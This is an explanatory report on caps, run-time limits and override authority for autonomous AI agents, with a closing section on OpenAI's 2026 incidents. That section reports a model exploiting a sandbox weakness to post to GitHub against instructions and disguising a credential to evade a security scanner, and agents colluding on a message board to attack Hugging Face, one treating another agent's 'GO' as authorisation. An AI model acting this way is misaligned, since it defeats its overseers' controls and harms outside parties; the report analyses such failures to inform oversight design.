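# Usage caps and run-time limits for autonomous AI agents, and who may override them

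## What a limit on an autonomous agent counts, and what overriding it means

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. It uses ordinary software such as a web browser, a command line, a database or an email account. Some agents finish in a minute, while others work overnight or for several days, and nobody watches most of what they do. Companies therefore set limits on the work, such as eight hours or $200, and must decide what happens when an agent reaches a limit before finishing and someone wants it to continue. Airlines, railways and hospitals have faced a similar question about their staff for decades, and their answers differ considerably.

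### How an agent keeps going

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the software around the model lets OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, carry out sustained work. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of the available tools and a description of the computer the agent is working on. It sends this prompt to the model as tokens, the small units of text that the model handles as numbers. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message to the user, which by Bolin's account can take hundreds of tool calls.

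No step in the cycle needs a person. The growing prompt would eventually exceed the context window, the number of tokens a model can handle in one call, but Codex automatically replaces a long history with a shorter one and continues. A person doesn't have to start the work either. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes agents that are started by a schedule or an outside event. It also describes a setting in which a second model checks the result whenever the agent is about to stop, and sends the agent back to work until it meets the goal or uses up its allotted turns.

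Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the path in advance, and recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Whoever sets a limit on an agent is therefore partly guessing how long the job should take.

A run is an agent's continuous work on a task, from its start, or from the last time a person authorised it to continue, until it stops. A cap is any preset upper limit on that work.

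### What a cap can count

In a hypothetical case, a company is moving two million customer records from an old database to a new one. At 22:00 an engineer locks the old database so that nobody can change records during the move, starts an agent on the job and goes home. The agent has two caps: eight hours of elapsed time, because customers need the service back at 06:00, and $200 of spending. One agent costs $20 an hour, so by 01:00 it has copied 1.2 million records for $60. It then reaches a block of records whose dates the new database rejects, and starts six copies of itself to work on repairs. Seven agents cost $140 an hour, so spending reaches $200 at 02:00 and the run stops with half of its permitted time unused.

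Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, state the general rule behind such a stop. Each resource *i*, such as tokens, tool calls or money, has a budget *b_i*, and *c_i(t)* is the amount used by time *t*. Every *c_i(t)* must stay within *b_i*, and exhausting any one budget ends the run. They measure how close a run is to ending by the largest of the ratios *c_i/b_i*, including the ratio of elapsed time to the time limit. In the migration, time is at 4/8 and money is at 200/200, so the largest ratio is 1.

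UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the model-testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates clock time from working time, which leaves out periods when the agent is waiting for computing capacity or a person's approval. Suppose that on another night the migration agent asks at 23:00, an hour into its run, whether it may delete the old tables, and nobody answers. By 06:00 it has used eight hours of clock time but only one of working time. UK AISI warns that a test can far outlast its working limit and advises setting a clock limit as well. Docker's *Budget*, the manual page for limits in that software company's agent tool, defends leaving out the time a user spends reading and typing, because otherwise the limit could expire during a coffee break. The two measures differ most for the agents in Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, which persist for weeks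 or months and are dormant for nearly all of that time. In this report, a run-time limit is a cap on clock time. Unlike a cap on working time, it bounds how long an agent can go without a person looking at it.

A step limit can be ambiguous because a step may be one call to the model or one message in the conversation, and a single call often produces several messages. Token use can also grow faster than the number of steps. Codex sends the conversation so far with every call, so if each step adds 1,000 tokens, the 200th call reads about 200,000 tokens and all 200 calls together read about 20 million. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the total. Shortening the history and reusing computation from earlier calls considerably reduce the computation needed. A money cap converts tokens into dollars at the model's price, so its accuracy depends on the price list. In Docker's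 tool, a model without a listed price adds nothing to the total, though a warning appears. UK AISI's software raises an error if anyone sets a cost limit without prices.

Copying an agent can make any of these counts meaningless. If each of the seven migration agents had had its own $200 allowance, the night could have cost $1,400. Docker therefore makes all agents under one budget share a single allowance, and Ye and Tan require the budgets an agent gives its helpers to fit within its own. Elapsed time doesn't account for copies. At 02:00 the clock shows four hours, but the agents have done ten agent-hours of work (the number of agents multiplied by the hours each has run): three by one agent in the first three hours and seven by all seven agents in the final hour.

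The last thing a limit can count is outward actions, such as emails sent, payments made or records deleted, which affect other people directly. Barking Iguana's *Putting Brakes on an Autonomous Agent*, a practitioner's blog post, describes an imagined invoice agent that retries a broken supplier website about forty times for each of 300 invoices, sending it 12,000 failed requests in a night. A cap on requests would have stopped this early. But a cap of any kind does little to prevent a single bad action, so what an agent can access has to be limited separately. An agent that stops after five steps can still use those steps to read or delete anything it has permission to access.

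### Hard, soft and absolute limits

A hard limit has a mechanism that stops the work, while a soft limit only warns or asks. An instruction to the agent to stop after three failed attempts is soft however firmly the engineer words it, because the model may produce a fourth attempt anyway. Similarly, Ye and Tan cite earlier experiments in which models often overran tight token budgets. Barking Iguana advises putting any bound that must hold into code that counts outside the model, where the model's output cannot alter it. A run can still exceed a hard limit. Docker's tool, for example, checks its budgets between turns, so a run can overshoot by whatever the current turn uses.

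An absolute limit is one that nobody has permission to lift while it applies. A limit can be hard without being absolute, because hardness depends on the mechanism rather than on who has permission to lift the limit. Docker's budget is hard because the run ends without a prompt to continue. It isn't absolute, because a person with access to the settings file can raise the budget before the next attempt, and the closing message shows the exact line to change. A company could set an absolute limit that isn't hard by forbidding everyone, including directors, to let an agent work past eight hours, but enforcing the ban only with a reminder email.

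When a run reaches its limit, the mechanism may pause it until a person decides whether to continue, or end it, so that further work requires a new run. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, proposes that agents periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises them. Docker pauses the run after a set number of iterations and offers to continue, but ends it when the budget runs out.

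Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and halts after sending two invitations. They propose that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. A safe stop leaves the work, and the systems it touches, in a state that harms no one. The migration's halt at 02:00 is not safe, because the old database is still locked and the new one is incomplete. To stop safely, the agent would have to finish or undo the current batch, unlock the old database, and leave a note of what it had copied and why it stopped.

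A cap also differs from a stop button, or "kill switch", because it acts even when nobody has noticed a problem. Ye and Tan retell a story of two agents that fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification and ran for eleven days, until a bill for $47,000 arrived. The story is second-hand and the figures may not be exact, but a button would not have helped a team that did not know anything was wrong, whereas a $500 cap would have ended the loop early. However, a cap does not measure the quality of the work, so a $200 cap will halt a faultless migration and let a destructive one continue until it has spent the same amount. Shavit and colleagues suggest something in between, an automatic shutdown when a risk indicator crosses a threshold, much as stock exchanges suspend trading after a set fall in prices.

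IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. It also discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to halt an agent that runs inside the customer's business. Lifting a cap raises the same question of authority, except that the person doing it wants the agent to keep working.

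### Overrides and the person who grants them

An override is any authorised departure from a limit, and there are three kinds. An extension adds a limited amount to one run, or to one duty period of a human worker, and is agreed at the time. At 02:00 the engineer on call might read the migration log, find that the repairs are working and allow another $80. A waiver is written permission from the operating organisation, with reasons, to exceed a limit in one case. The head of operations might sign one a week ahead to let this migration run for twelve hours because the database is unusually large. An exemption is a regulator's suspension of a limit for a class of people, firms or events. If a financial regulator capped every bank's agents at eight hours, it could suspend that cap for all the banks that lost data in the same fire.

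Several actions let an agent keep running without overriding its limit. Docker keeps its budget counters in the server's memory, so restarting the server resets them to zero even when the old conversation resumes. An engineer who restarted it at 02:00 would give the migration agent another $200 without anyone having decided to. Raising the cap for all future runs changes the limit itself. Someone who presses "continue" every hour can also string short runs together indefinitely, each of them authorised. A cumulative limit, which caps the total over a longer period such as a week or a month, guards against this.

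An override must be authorised by an accountable person, meaning a named human who has the authority to grant it and answers for the result. Naming "the operations team" is not enough, because nobody in particular will have made the choice. Who has authority depends on whose limit it is. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer of the model, the deployer who builds a product on it and the user who gives it a task. Any of them may have set the cap, and a user who can lift her own limit cannot lift the deployer's.

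The person must also know what she is approving. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that human approval is fallible. The useful questions are when to ask for it, what information to provide and what mechanism to use. Shavit and colleagues worry that people who must approve many actions quickly will rubber-stamp them. The engineer learns almost nothing from a box that reads "Budget reached. Continue?" at 02:00. She needs to know how many records have moved, why there are suddenly seven agents, and what state the two databases will be in if she says no.

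The engineer answers for the result if the decision can be traced to her and she bears some consequence if it was a bad one. The white paper sets a weaker standard. It calls for at least one "human entity", which can be a corporation, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. That may be enough to get a victim compensated, but it puts less pressure on the engineer than personal accountability would.

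### Why anyone sets a cap

The most obvious reason to limit an agent is cost, and a closely related one is shared capacity. PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* describes an agent that tends an inbox overnight and by morning has used more computing power than most subscribers use in a month, on a flat fee of $20. Another reason is error. Anthropic's guide to building agents warns that mistakes can compound. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100 and nothing corrects the failures, a 100-step task finishes without error about 37% of the time, and a 200-step task about 13%. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly than this. The last reason is unreviewed action, meaning everything an agent does to the outside world between one human check and the next. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls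 after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a news report based on banking and industry sources, illustrates several of these reasons. One unnamed source describes banks limiting how long their agents work and how much they do, to contain both the cost and the damage if something goes wrong.

Who should be able to lift a cap depends partly on why it was set. If a $200 cap is only a budget, whoever pays the bill can raise it without anyone else's approval. If it was set to make a person review the agent's work before it continues, rather than to limit spending, then extending it before anyone has read the log defeats the purpose, even if the right manager signed the extension.

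A description of a limit, for machines or for people, therefore needs to include more than its number. It needs to state what the limit counts, who may lift it, on what grounds and with what record, and what remains fixed after someone lifts it. In the migration, the engineer may add $80 at 02:00, and the log will show her name and reason, but her approval doesn't change the fact that customers need their service at 06:00.

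## Limits in use and proposed for AI agents

Commercial agent products offer many limits that a company could set on the database migration. Most save money or free up machines, and vendors largely let the customer decide who may raise them. Researchers have proposed stricter limits aimed at safety.

### Caps in three products

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work through a task unattended in what the company calls print mode. Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists two caps for such runs. The first limits the number of turns, and Claude Code exits with an error when it reaches that limit. There is no turn limit unless someone sets one. The second limits spending in dollars, including spending by helper agents. If the engineer had started the migration with a $200 cap, Claude Code would have blocked any new helpers at 02:00 and stopped those still running in the background. Versions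 before 2.1.217 do not enforce the cap on helpers in this way.

The engineer sets both caps in the command that starts the run. She can choose any figure, and after a stop she can resume the same conversation with a higher one. Neither cap option has a field for a reason or a second person's approval. A separate setting covers permission requests that nobody is there to answer. If she sets it to "none", Claude Code denies them. The agent that asked at 23:00 whether it could delete the old tables would then have been refused instead of waiting all night.

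OpenAI's Codex has had a command for long unattended work since April 2026. The user sets a goal, and Codex keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up the configured token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). When the tokens run out, the software marks the goal as limited by its budget and instructs the model to wrap up (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode*). This is gentler than exiting with an error, because a migration agent, for example, can unlock the old database and leave a note. How well it does so depends on the model, and wrapping up presumably uses some tokens beyond the budget.

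According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the user can also pause, resume or clear a goal. Since version 0.133.0, a paused goal stays paused when she reopens the session, until she resumes it. Vaughan explains that this keeps someone who returns to a session for unrelated work from accidentally restarting an expensive job. In the terms used here, reopening the session does not authorise a new run.

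Codex users face a second limit, the usage allowance in their subscription. On the $20 Plus plan, they can buy credits from OpenAI to extend it. Letting users pay to exceed this limit is reasonable because it only rations computing capacity.

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs customers' agents on a service called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which has more default limits. In the version where AWS also supplies the agent's loop, a request to the agent ends after 75 cycles of reasoning and action or after one hour, unless the customer changes these limits. AWS calls them "hard caps" against runaway agents. Under the defaults, the migration would have stopped by 23:00, with about 400,000 of its two million records copied.

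There is no default cap on tokens, and AWS defines the optional cap as counting only the tokens that the model generates. The cap therefore excludes the tokens the model reads, which account for most of the work in a long run. In the earlier example of 200 calls, the model read 20 million tokens but could have generated at most about 200,000.

Each AgentCore session normally runs on its own small virtual machine. By default, AWS shuts the machine down after 15 idle minutes or eight hours after it started, whichever comes first. The customer can shorten either time to as little as one minute, but nobody at the customer can raise either above eight hours. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* notes that a session can resume on a new machine, where the time limits start again. The agent's work can therefore continue past eight hours without anyone granting an override.

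In August 2026 AWS added a second type of machine with a limit of 14 days, 42 times as long as the first type's. Tarre (2026), in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, describes it as meant for agents that must run continuously. The customer sets one lifetime for the agent and another for the pool of servers it runs on, and the agent's cannot exceed the pool's. A company could let developers set the agent's lifetime and an operations manager set the pool's. AWS also applies quotas to each account. According to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, its support staff can raise some of these on request but cannot raise others.

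Recording a change to a limit matters as much as controlling who may make it. AWS advises customers to document why they chose a timeout, but the settings don't require it. Its logging service, CloudTrail, can show who made a request and when, but the company would have to record the reason itself. AWS's *Log Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway API calls with CloudTrail* describes this logging for the Gateway, which is a separate component from the one that holds the lifetime settings.

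Idle limits are even easier to get around. Cloudflare evicts an agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds of inactivity, but developers can program the agent to send a regular signal that resets the timer. Cloudflare openly provides this function because the timer exists only to avoid paying for idle machines.

Agents can already outlast many of these defaults. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* reports a test in which the model GPT-5.3-Codex worked on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption. That is about 25 times AgentCore's default limit for one request and three times the maximum lifetime of its small virtual machines. This was a single demonstration that OpenAI chose to publish, so it is weak evidence about typical runs.

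### Osogami's limit on consecutive actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) that regulators should limit how many actions an agent takes on its own, to reduce the risk of human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe.

Osogami argues that existing rules rely on the wrong measure. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). But an agent also becomes more capable through the computation it does while working. Osogami doesn't think limiting this computation would work well either. Several copies can search for a solution in parallel, and an agent can store the results of one run for use in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends.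 Monitoring the world for signs of danger is no easier, because nobody knows which conditions would precede a global catastrophe. Actions are easier to limit, because designers choose which ones are possible and the agent can keep track of those it takes.

Under the proposal, a developer or deployer would submit three things to the regulator. The first is an action space, a list of what the agent may do by itself, such as searching the web or calling specific software. It must exclude anything that could cause a catastrophe in a single step. The second is an autonomy limit *T*, the largest number of consecutive actions the agent may take before a human has to intervene. Not every action has to count towards *T*. For example, each call to outside software might count, while generating a token might not. The third is evidence that sequences of actions shorter than *T* are safe.

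Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. An agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T*−1 actions are strongly acceptable from any normal starting state of the world. For example, if an agent limited to 100 actions works for some time without any sign of danger, the regulator can class sequences of 100 as strongly acceptable and allow 101. A regulator who believed that risk changes slowly with length could raise the limit in larger steps. Different types of agent would have different lists of sequences and different limits. Osogami says he intends this process to slow the growth of autonomy.

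An agent that reaches *T* without finishing may consult a human and continue under careful supervision, so *T* limits only unsupervised work. Human approval alone would not justify resetting the count to zero, because the evidence concerns *T* actions that begin in a state of the world that would normally occur without the agent. After *T* actions, the agent has changed that state. A reset would be justified only if the reviewer had checked that the changes left things normal. In the migration, the engineer would have to inspect both databases before allowing another *T* actions.

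Companies could also evade the limit by splitting a long sequence among several agents that each stay below *T*. Osogami therefore combines the agents' actions into a graph showing which agents depend on which others' work, and applies the limit to the whole graph. A graph with *N* actions is acceptable if all graphs with *N*−1 are strongly acceptable. A central controller can count the actions, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. The seven migration agents would thus share one allowance, much as agents in Docker's tool share one budget. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. If two firms' purchasing agents each bought half a country's stock of a medicine, neither agent would detect that it was part of a larger graph.

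### Whether safety at T−1 carries over to T

The weak point of the proposal is the step from *T*−1 to *T*. For example, a bank might release a very large payment only after five officers have approved it from their own accounts. An agent with access to all five accounts needs five actions to enter the approvals and a sixth to release the money. Tests limited to five actions will therefore never show a loss, however many the bank runs, but an agent allowed six actions can release the whole payment.

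Excluding dangerous actions from the list does not obviously help. Osogami's test is whether an action is acceptable by itself in a normal state. The release command passes because the bank's system would reject it without the approvals, so it is dangerous only in combination with them. A careful designer might notice this combination and remove the command, but the limit is meant to guard against combinations that nobody has noticed.

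Osogami handles the problem in an appendix by making an assumption about smoothness. Let *g*(*z*) measure the danger of a sequence *z*, which is acceptable if *g*(*z*) ≤ 0, and let *d* be the distance between two sequences. He assumes that

|*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *z*′),

so the danger cannot rise by more than the distance. If a sequence is known to have *g* ≤ −1, and a new one is at distance 1 from it, then the new one has *g* ≤ 0 and is acceptable. The conclusion does follow from the assumption. In the bank, however, the assumption is false, since the danger jumps at the sixth action, and no number of harmless five-action runs would reveal this. Osogami acknowledges that his assumptions fail for some action spaces and that their validity has to come from empirical study. That is a fair concession, but it leaves the regulator needing evidence about exactly the sequences that it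 has not yet allowed.

His measure of distance is also a problem. His simplest suggestion is the difference in length, which makes the distance between any two sequences of 100 actions zero. The inequality then requires them to be equally dangerous, even if one agent sends 100 emails and another deletes 100 databases. Letting *g*(*T*) stand for the worst sequence of up to *T* actions could repair this. The assumption would then be that each added action makes the worst case only slightly worse, which is coherent but still very hard to check. An agent with just ten possible actions has 10^100 different sequences of length 100, so the evidence can cover only a sample of them.

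Even a correct smoothness assumption justifies only one extension of the limit. The old sequence had a margin of safety (*g* ≤ −1), but we know only that *g* ≤ 0 for the new one, so the developer needs new evidence before extending the limit again. If that evidence is too coarse to detect small increases in risk, those increases can add up. Suppose each extra action raises the chance of a serious accident by one in 10,000, which a trial of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss. A regulator who approved 1,000 such extensions, because each new limit looked no worse than the last, would have raised the chance by ten percentage points. Comparing each new limit with the original one would reveal the difference much sooner.

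I put less weight on a further objection, that the agent might not stop at *T*, because the remedy is fairly clear. Ordinary software outside the model can count the agent's actions. Osogami instead suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that it counts its own actions and shuts itself down. This is a strange choice, since he worries elsewhere in the paper about agents that deceive humans. He lists reliable halting as an open question and relies on legal penalties for developers who evade the rules.

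### Long-lived permission and short-lived authority

An agent that processes invoices every night starts work when nobody is present, and the company's rules may have changed since the previous night. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes handling this with "standing delegation". The owner signs a long-lived permission that identifies the agent and sets its schedule, the most it may ever do and a fixed expiry date. The agent cannot act on this permission directly. At the start of each cycle, the software uses the permission to issue a narrower, short-lived authority that refers to the current version of the owner's rules. If the owner tightens the rules on Tuesday afternoon, the new rules apply on Tuesday night without anyone reauthorising the agent.

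This makes it easier to stop an agent and reduces the harm a thief could do with a stolen credential, but it does not require anyone to review the agent's work. With a one-year permission and one hour of authority each night, the invoice agent could work for 365 hours after a single signature, and every run would be within the limit. A company that wanted a person to review the total would have to add a cumulative limit or choose an earlier expiry date. This gap is common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that the main unresolved problems are enforcing rules while an agent is running and limiting the cumulative effect of its actions.

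In the same design, a human reviewer can approve an action that needs review but can't override the owner's delegation. The software checks each proposed action against the delegation, the owner's rules of behaviour and a description of the action's effects supplied by the site where it would take place, then applies the strictest answer. In one example, an advertising agent proposes a campaign that the delegation permits but the rules of behaviour require a human to approve first. If the delegation had excluded campaigns, the owner would have had to sign a new one. The software also produces a signed receipt showing which version of each rule applied, so an auditor can reconstruct the decision. Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported any test results, and the design only works if the agent can't bypass the checks.

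An approval can also go out of date before the agent uses it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever the evidence that justified it changes, up to a ceiling chosen by the person who delegated the work. In Shajari's example, the software authorises and queues a trading agent's order. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the software to reduce the agent's trading limit, and a gateway rejects the order because it was authorised under the earlier limit. The tests so far cover only simulated trading. Under this proposal, the extra $80 granted for the migration at 02:00 would lapse if the repairs started failing at 03:00, because the engineer approved the money based on a log that showed them working.

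### What laws and official guidance require

The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements on interruption and responsibility. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

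These duties do not yet apply, and they cover only high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. An agent that copies customer records from one database to another would normally fall outside them. Neither article sets a maximum run time or specifies who may extend a run. Article 26 comes close to requiring an accountable person, since it requires an overseer with real authority, but it does not make that person answerable for the result.

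In January 2026, Singapore's government published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary for companies. It advises them to restrict an agent's autonomy and access to tools in advance, allocate responsibility among the people involved, and define checkpoints where a human must approve the next step, for example before an irreversible action. Because these checkpoints depend on what the agent is about to do, an agent that never reached one could work indefinitely.

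American proposals in late 2026 have mostly been about stopping a system that has already become dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order such a system to be slowed down or shut down (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. He had vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from training a model until they were able to shut it down completely.

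The American measures, the EU articles and the Singaporean framework do not limit how many hours an agent may run without a person checking it. Except in uses the EU classes as high-risk, they would allow a company to leave an agent running unattended for the full 14 days that AgentCore permits.

If a run caused damage after someone had extended it, a court would have to apply general liability law. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) suggests dividing agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, and developers and providers would bear more as users lost control. The proposal is modeled on British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car from liability while it drives itself. Interface adds that a prompt or an override feature could shift responsibility back to the user if the user is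 required and able to intervene. On this view, an engineer who extends a run after reading the log takes responsibility for what follows, but one who sees only a dollar figure and a "continue" button has a good argument that the vendor should share it.

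## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI ran some of its own agents for days at a time on its research and testing computers. Several got past the restrictions meant to contain them, and the company has since published many of the times when agents acted, alarms went off and staff intervened. These times provide some basis for inferring whether a run-time limit would have prevented each incident, but neither OpenAI nor its outside investigators tested such a limit.

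### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited number of staff used it under monitoring. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes behaviour during this internal use that earlier tests had not revealed.

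In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model tried to follow the benchmark's instructions, but its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, blocked it. It looked for a weakness in the sandbox, found one after an hour and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner would miss it.

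OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it to a limited group. It turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models remembered their instructions less well on long runs, so it trained the model to remember them. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done in a session. The main addition was a monitor that examines the whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false.

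These safeguards don't cap duration, so a session can apparently run for weeks if the monitor flags nothing. The person who lifts a pause is also the person who wants the work finished, and OpenAI mentions neither a second approver nor a written reason. In the database migration, the engineer would lift the pause herself at 02:00.

A short run-time limit might well have prevented the GitHub post. The model spent the hour searching for a weakness after it had already done the research, so even a limit of a few hours could have ended the run before the post. But that limit could also have ended the research, and a model that must stop after a few hours is not much use for problems that take days. This is presumably why OpenAI chose to watch the sessions more closely instead of shortening them.

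The evidence that the monitor works is fairly limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only ones that OpenAI judged minor. It gave no figures and acknowledged that a replayed agent may not misbehave the same way again. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention since it restored access several weeks earlier. It published these findings on 20 July, the day its security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into another company.

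### The attack on Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof that it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards it applies to customers' agents. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other, but they shared a server from which they could install software packages.

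In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the problem to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on this server. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

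The main events after that were as follows, with times in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent posts the first message on a new message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data to an agent |
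| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alarm |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main message board. Those 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made errors, so the details are less certain than the overall scale.

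Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything, but they assumed that the grading software would also check their method. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. The attack gained them nothing, because the software never checked the method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that many agents kept going days after they had found the correct flag.

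METR gives run length in tokens, often many millions, and OpenAI had some of the figures removed as trade secrets. For a few agents, the two reports together give a minimum run time in hours. The agent that found the Hugging Face tokens also found how to make the server disclose data, so it ran for at least 19 hours. Another agent joined the board early on 9 July and was still assigning work to others on 11 July.

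The agents also improvised a way of giving each other permission. One was about to run code on Hugging Face's computers but paused after noting in its reasoning that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. An agent that stops to ask permission is therefore safe only if it can tell who has the authority to grant it. A few other agents refused to take part, though no person had told them to refuse.

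### Whether a time limit would have prevented the attack

Some direct evidence suggests that shorter runs would have helped. OpenAI gave its agents different allowances of reasoning tokens, some far above what its customers can use, and found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board. Because OpenAI set the allowances, this is better evidence than a comparison of agents that happened to run for a long time. OpenAI could also have set a low allowance for the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, even with extra hours. But the test was meant to find out what the models could do with plenty of time, and a low allowance would have hidden any new ability to solve those tasks.

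A time limit on each agent would probably have delayed the attack, but the board carried work from one run to the next. With an eight-hour limit, the agent that found the tokens at 09:41 on 10 July would have stopped by 17:41 at the latest, 11 hours before it got data out of Hugging Face. But the tokens were already on the board for any other agent to use, and OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found key material that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access.

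Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, as they might have under a shared time limit. Those that stopped included all the central coordinators that METR had identified. METR does not know why this happened. A limit counted from the start of each run is an unlikely cause, because the agents came from two batches with different starting times. Activity against Hugging Face then fell considerably, which METR attributes partly to the lack of useful results. But once the agents had access, far fewer of them were enough to do serious damage. According to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents collected database credentials that afternoon and downloaded private source code just after midnight.

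A limit on the whole test looks more promising. The first message on the new board came about 60 hours before Hugging Face's server disclosed anything, so a rule that stopped every agent after 48 hours, and kept them stopped until someone had reviewed the test, would have taken effect in time. However, OpenAI had just done something similar by accident. The crash on 4 July led to a halt of several days and a wiped message board, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of being restarted. The leaders handling that incident had not realized the messages were significant, although an internal team had seen some in May and the staff on call had identified the board in June. The agents' model had also gone through training while the first board existed, so the habit remained after the board was wiped.

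The reviewer would have had to know what to look for, and the decision of 27 June suggests they might not have. The staff who made that decision had the essential facts and let the run continue. A compulsory stop might have changed their decision, because they would have needed a reason to restart the run rather than a reason to halt it, but this is a guess, since they had no such rule.

Caps can also have side effects. The agents already had limited budgets for their tasks, and METR found that some sought out others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Because an agent near its cap had less to lose, a company that uses caps should watch the end of a run at least as closely as the beginning.

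OpenAI puts more emphasis on monitoring. It had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If "breached" refers to the first disclosure of data, at 04:38 on 11 July, the alert would have come by 04:38 on 10 July, five hours before any agent found the tokens. Staff could have prevented the whole attack by acting on the alert promptly. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring during the investigation to catch behaviour it already knew had occurred.

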